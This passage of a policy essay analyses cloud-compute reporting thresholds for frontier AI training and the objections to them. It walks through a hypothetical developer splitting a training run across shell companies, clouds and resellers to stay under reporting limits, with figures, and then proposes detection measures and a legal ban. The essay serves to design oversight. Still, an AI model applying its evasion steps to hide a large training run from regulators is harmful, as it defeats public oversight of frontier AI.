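Suppose the government adopts a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wants to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ without anyone noticing. The developer sets up five shell companies and rents computers from three clouds and two resellers. Reseller D uses Cloud A's machines, and Reseller E uses Cloud B's.

| Supplier | Operations | Share of threshold | H100 chip-hours |
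|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 20.8 million |
| Cloud B | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 17.4 million |
| Cloud C | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 13.9 million |
| Reseller D | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 13.9 million |
| Reseller E | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 15% | 10.4 million |
| Total | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 110% | 76.4 million |

No supplier sees enough to trigger even the 50% warning. Cloud A's machines perform half the threshold amount, but Cloud A doesn't know that its own customer and Reseller D's are the same developer.

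Training on all five at once would be slow, because the chips in a run constantly exchange results and need very fast connections. The developer could instead use the suppliers in turn. It would train on Cloud A for about 25 days, save the partly trained model, move it to Cloud B and continue. With 35,400 chips at each stage, the whole run would take about 90 days.

But few suppliers have 35,400 chips to spare, and a customer would normally have to negotiate such an order with a sales team. A second threshold, for the number of chips a customer rents at once, would therefore help. If renting 10,000 chips triggered a full check, a developer staying just below that number would need about 320 days instead of 90.

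To discover the split itself, the suppliers would have to combine records that contain:

- the people who own or control each customer, with a government identifier for each person
- the final customer behind each reseller's order
- the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the dates
- whether the work looked like training
- any transfer to another cloud large enough to be a half-trained model

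If the records contained only company names, they would show five unrelated customers. With the owners' identifiers, someone could add the shares and get 110%. If the two resellers withheld their customers' names, the total would be only 75%, which would trigger a warning but not a report. The developer could still get around the comparison by paying five different people to pose as owners, so the government would also have to investigate some large customers itself, as Egan and Heim suggest.

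The suppliers would also have to share records of customers well below the reporting threshold. If sharing began at 50% of the threshold, none of these five suppliers would share anything. If it began at 10%, the developer would need at least 12 suppliers to stay hidden. A customer at the 10% level spends about $14 million on chips, so almost all customers' records would still stay private.

Egan and Heim propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. It could show that Clouds A and B share a customer, but someone would still need to add up that customer's computing use across both. A government office is probably better suited to do this than a group of competitors, which would also have to worry about antitrust law.

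The law should also prohibit developers from deliberately splitting a training run to stay below the threshold for checks. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports, and Congress made this a crime. Without a similar ban, a developer could split its training run openly.

### Objections

Cost was a reasonable objection to the 2024 rule, which covered companies of all sizes and even free trials. At $2 per check, a cloud company with a million foreign customers would pay $2 million. The department tried to reduce the burden by letting resellers adopt their supplier's procedures and offering exemptions to companies with good security practices. The objection is much weaker against a rule with a high threshold, because even a $50,000 investigation would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $50 million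 training run.

The objection about confidentiality is harder to dismiss. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about customers' personal and commercial information. *Comments to the Department of Commerce* (2024), by the technology think tank ITIF, warned that creating and sharing customer records would introduce new privacy risks. Egan and Heim reply that chip-hours and network layouts are already in the cloud company's order and billing records. However, the existence of a large training run may itself be a secret, and Google and Amazon rent out computers while developing their own models. This is another reason to send the records to a government office and keep them from rival companies.

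Customers could also move to foreign clouds. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, argued that the proposed rule would make American cloud companies less competitive abroad. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen, supported the identity checks but recommended that the department delay reports on AI training until allies adopted matching rules. This compromise makes sense for foreign customers, who can switch suppliers more easily if only American companies report them.

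The United States can limit this movement by controlling advanced chips. The November rule applies to covered chips wherever they are, including in foreign clouds with no American owner, but a cloud can avoid it by using Chinese chips. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that banning all Chinese customers from American clouds would encourage China to build its own capacity and leave the United States unable to see what those customers were doing.

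Privately owned hardware is the biggest gap in these checks. The companies most likely to train a frontier model often own their data centres or have close partnerships with a cloud company. If Google trains a model on its own chips, an identity check achieves nothing because Google is its own customer. Egan and Heim suggest extending record-keeping to such companies, which would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues agree that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal.

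The government already knows who these companies are, but it needs to know what they are training. It should require anyone who owns enough chips for a frontier run to report large runs directly, and it should compare those reports with chip sales and electricity use. Customer checks would then mainly help find developers the government doesn't know about.
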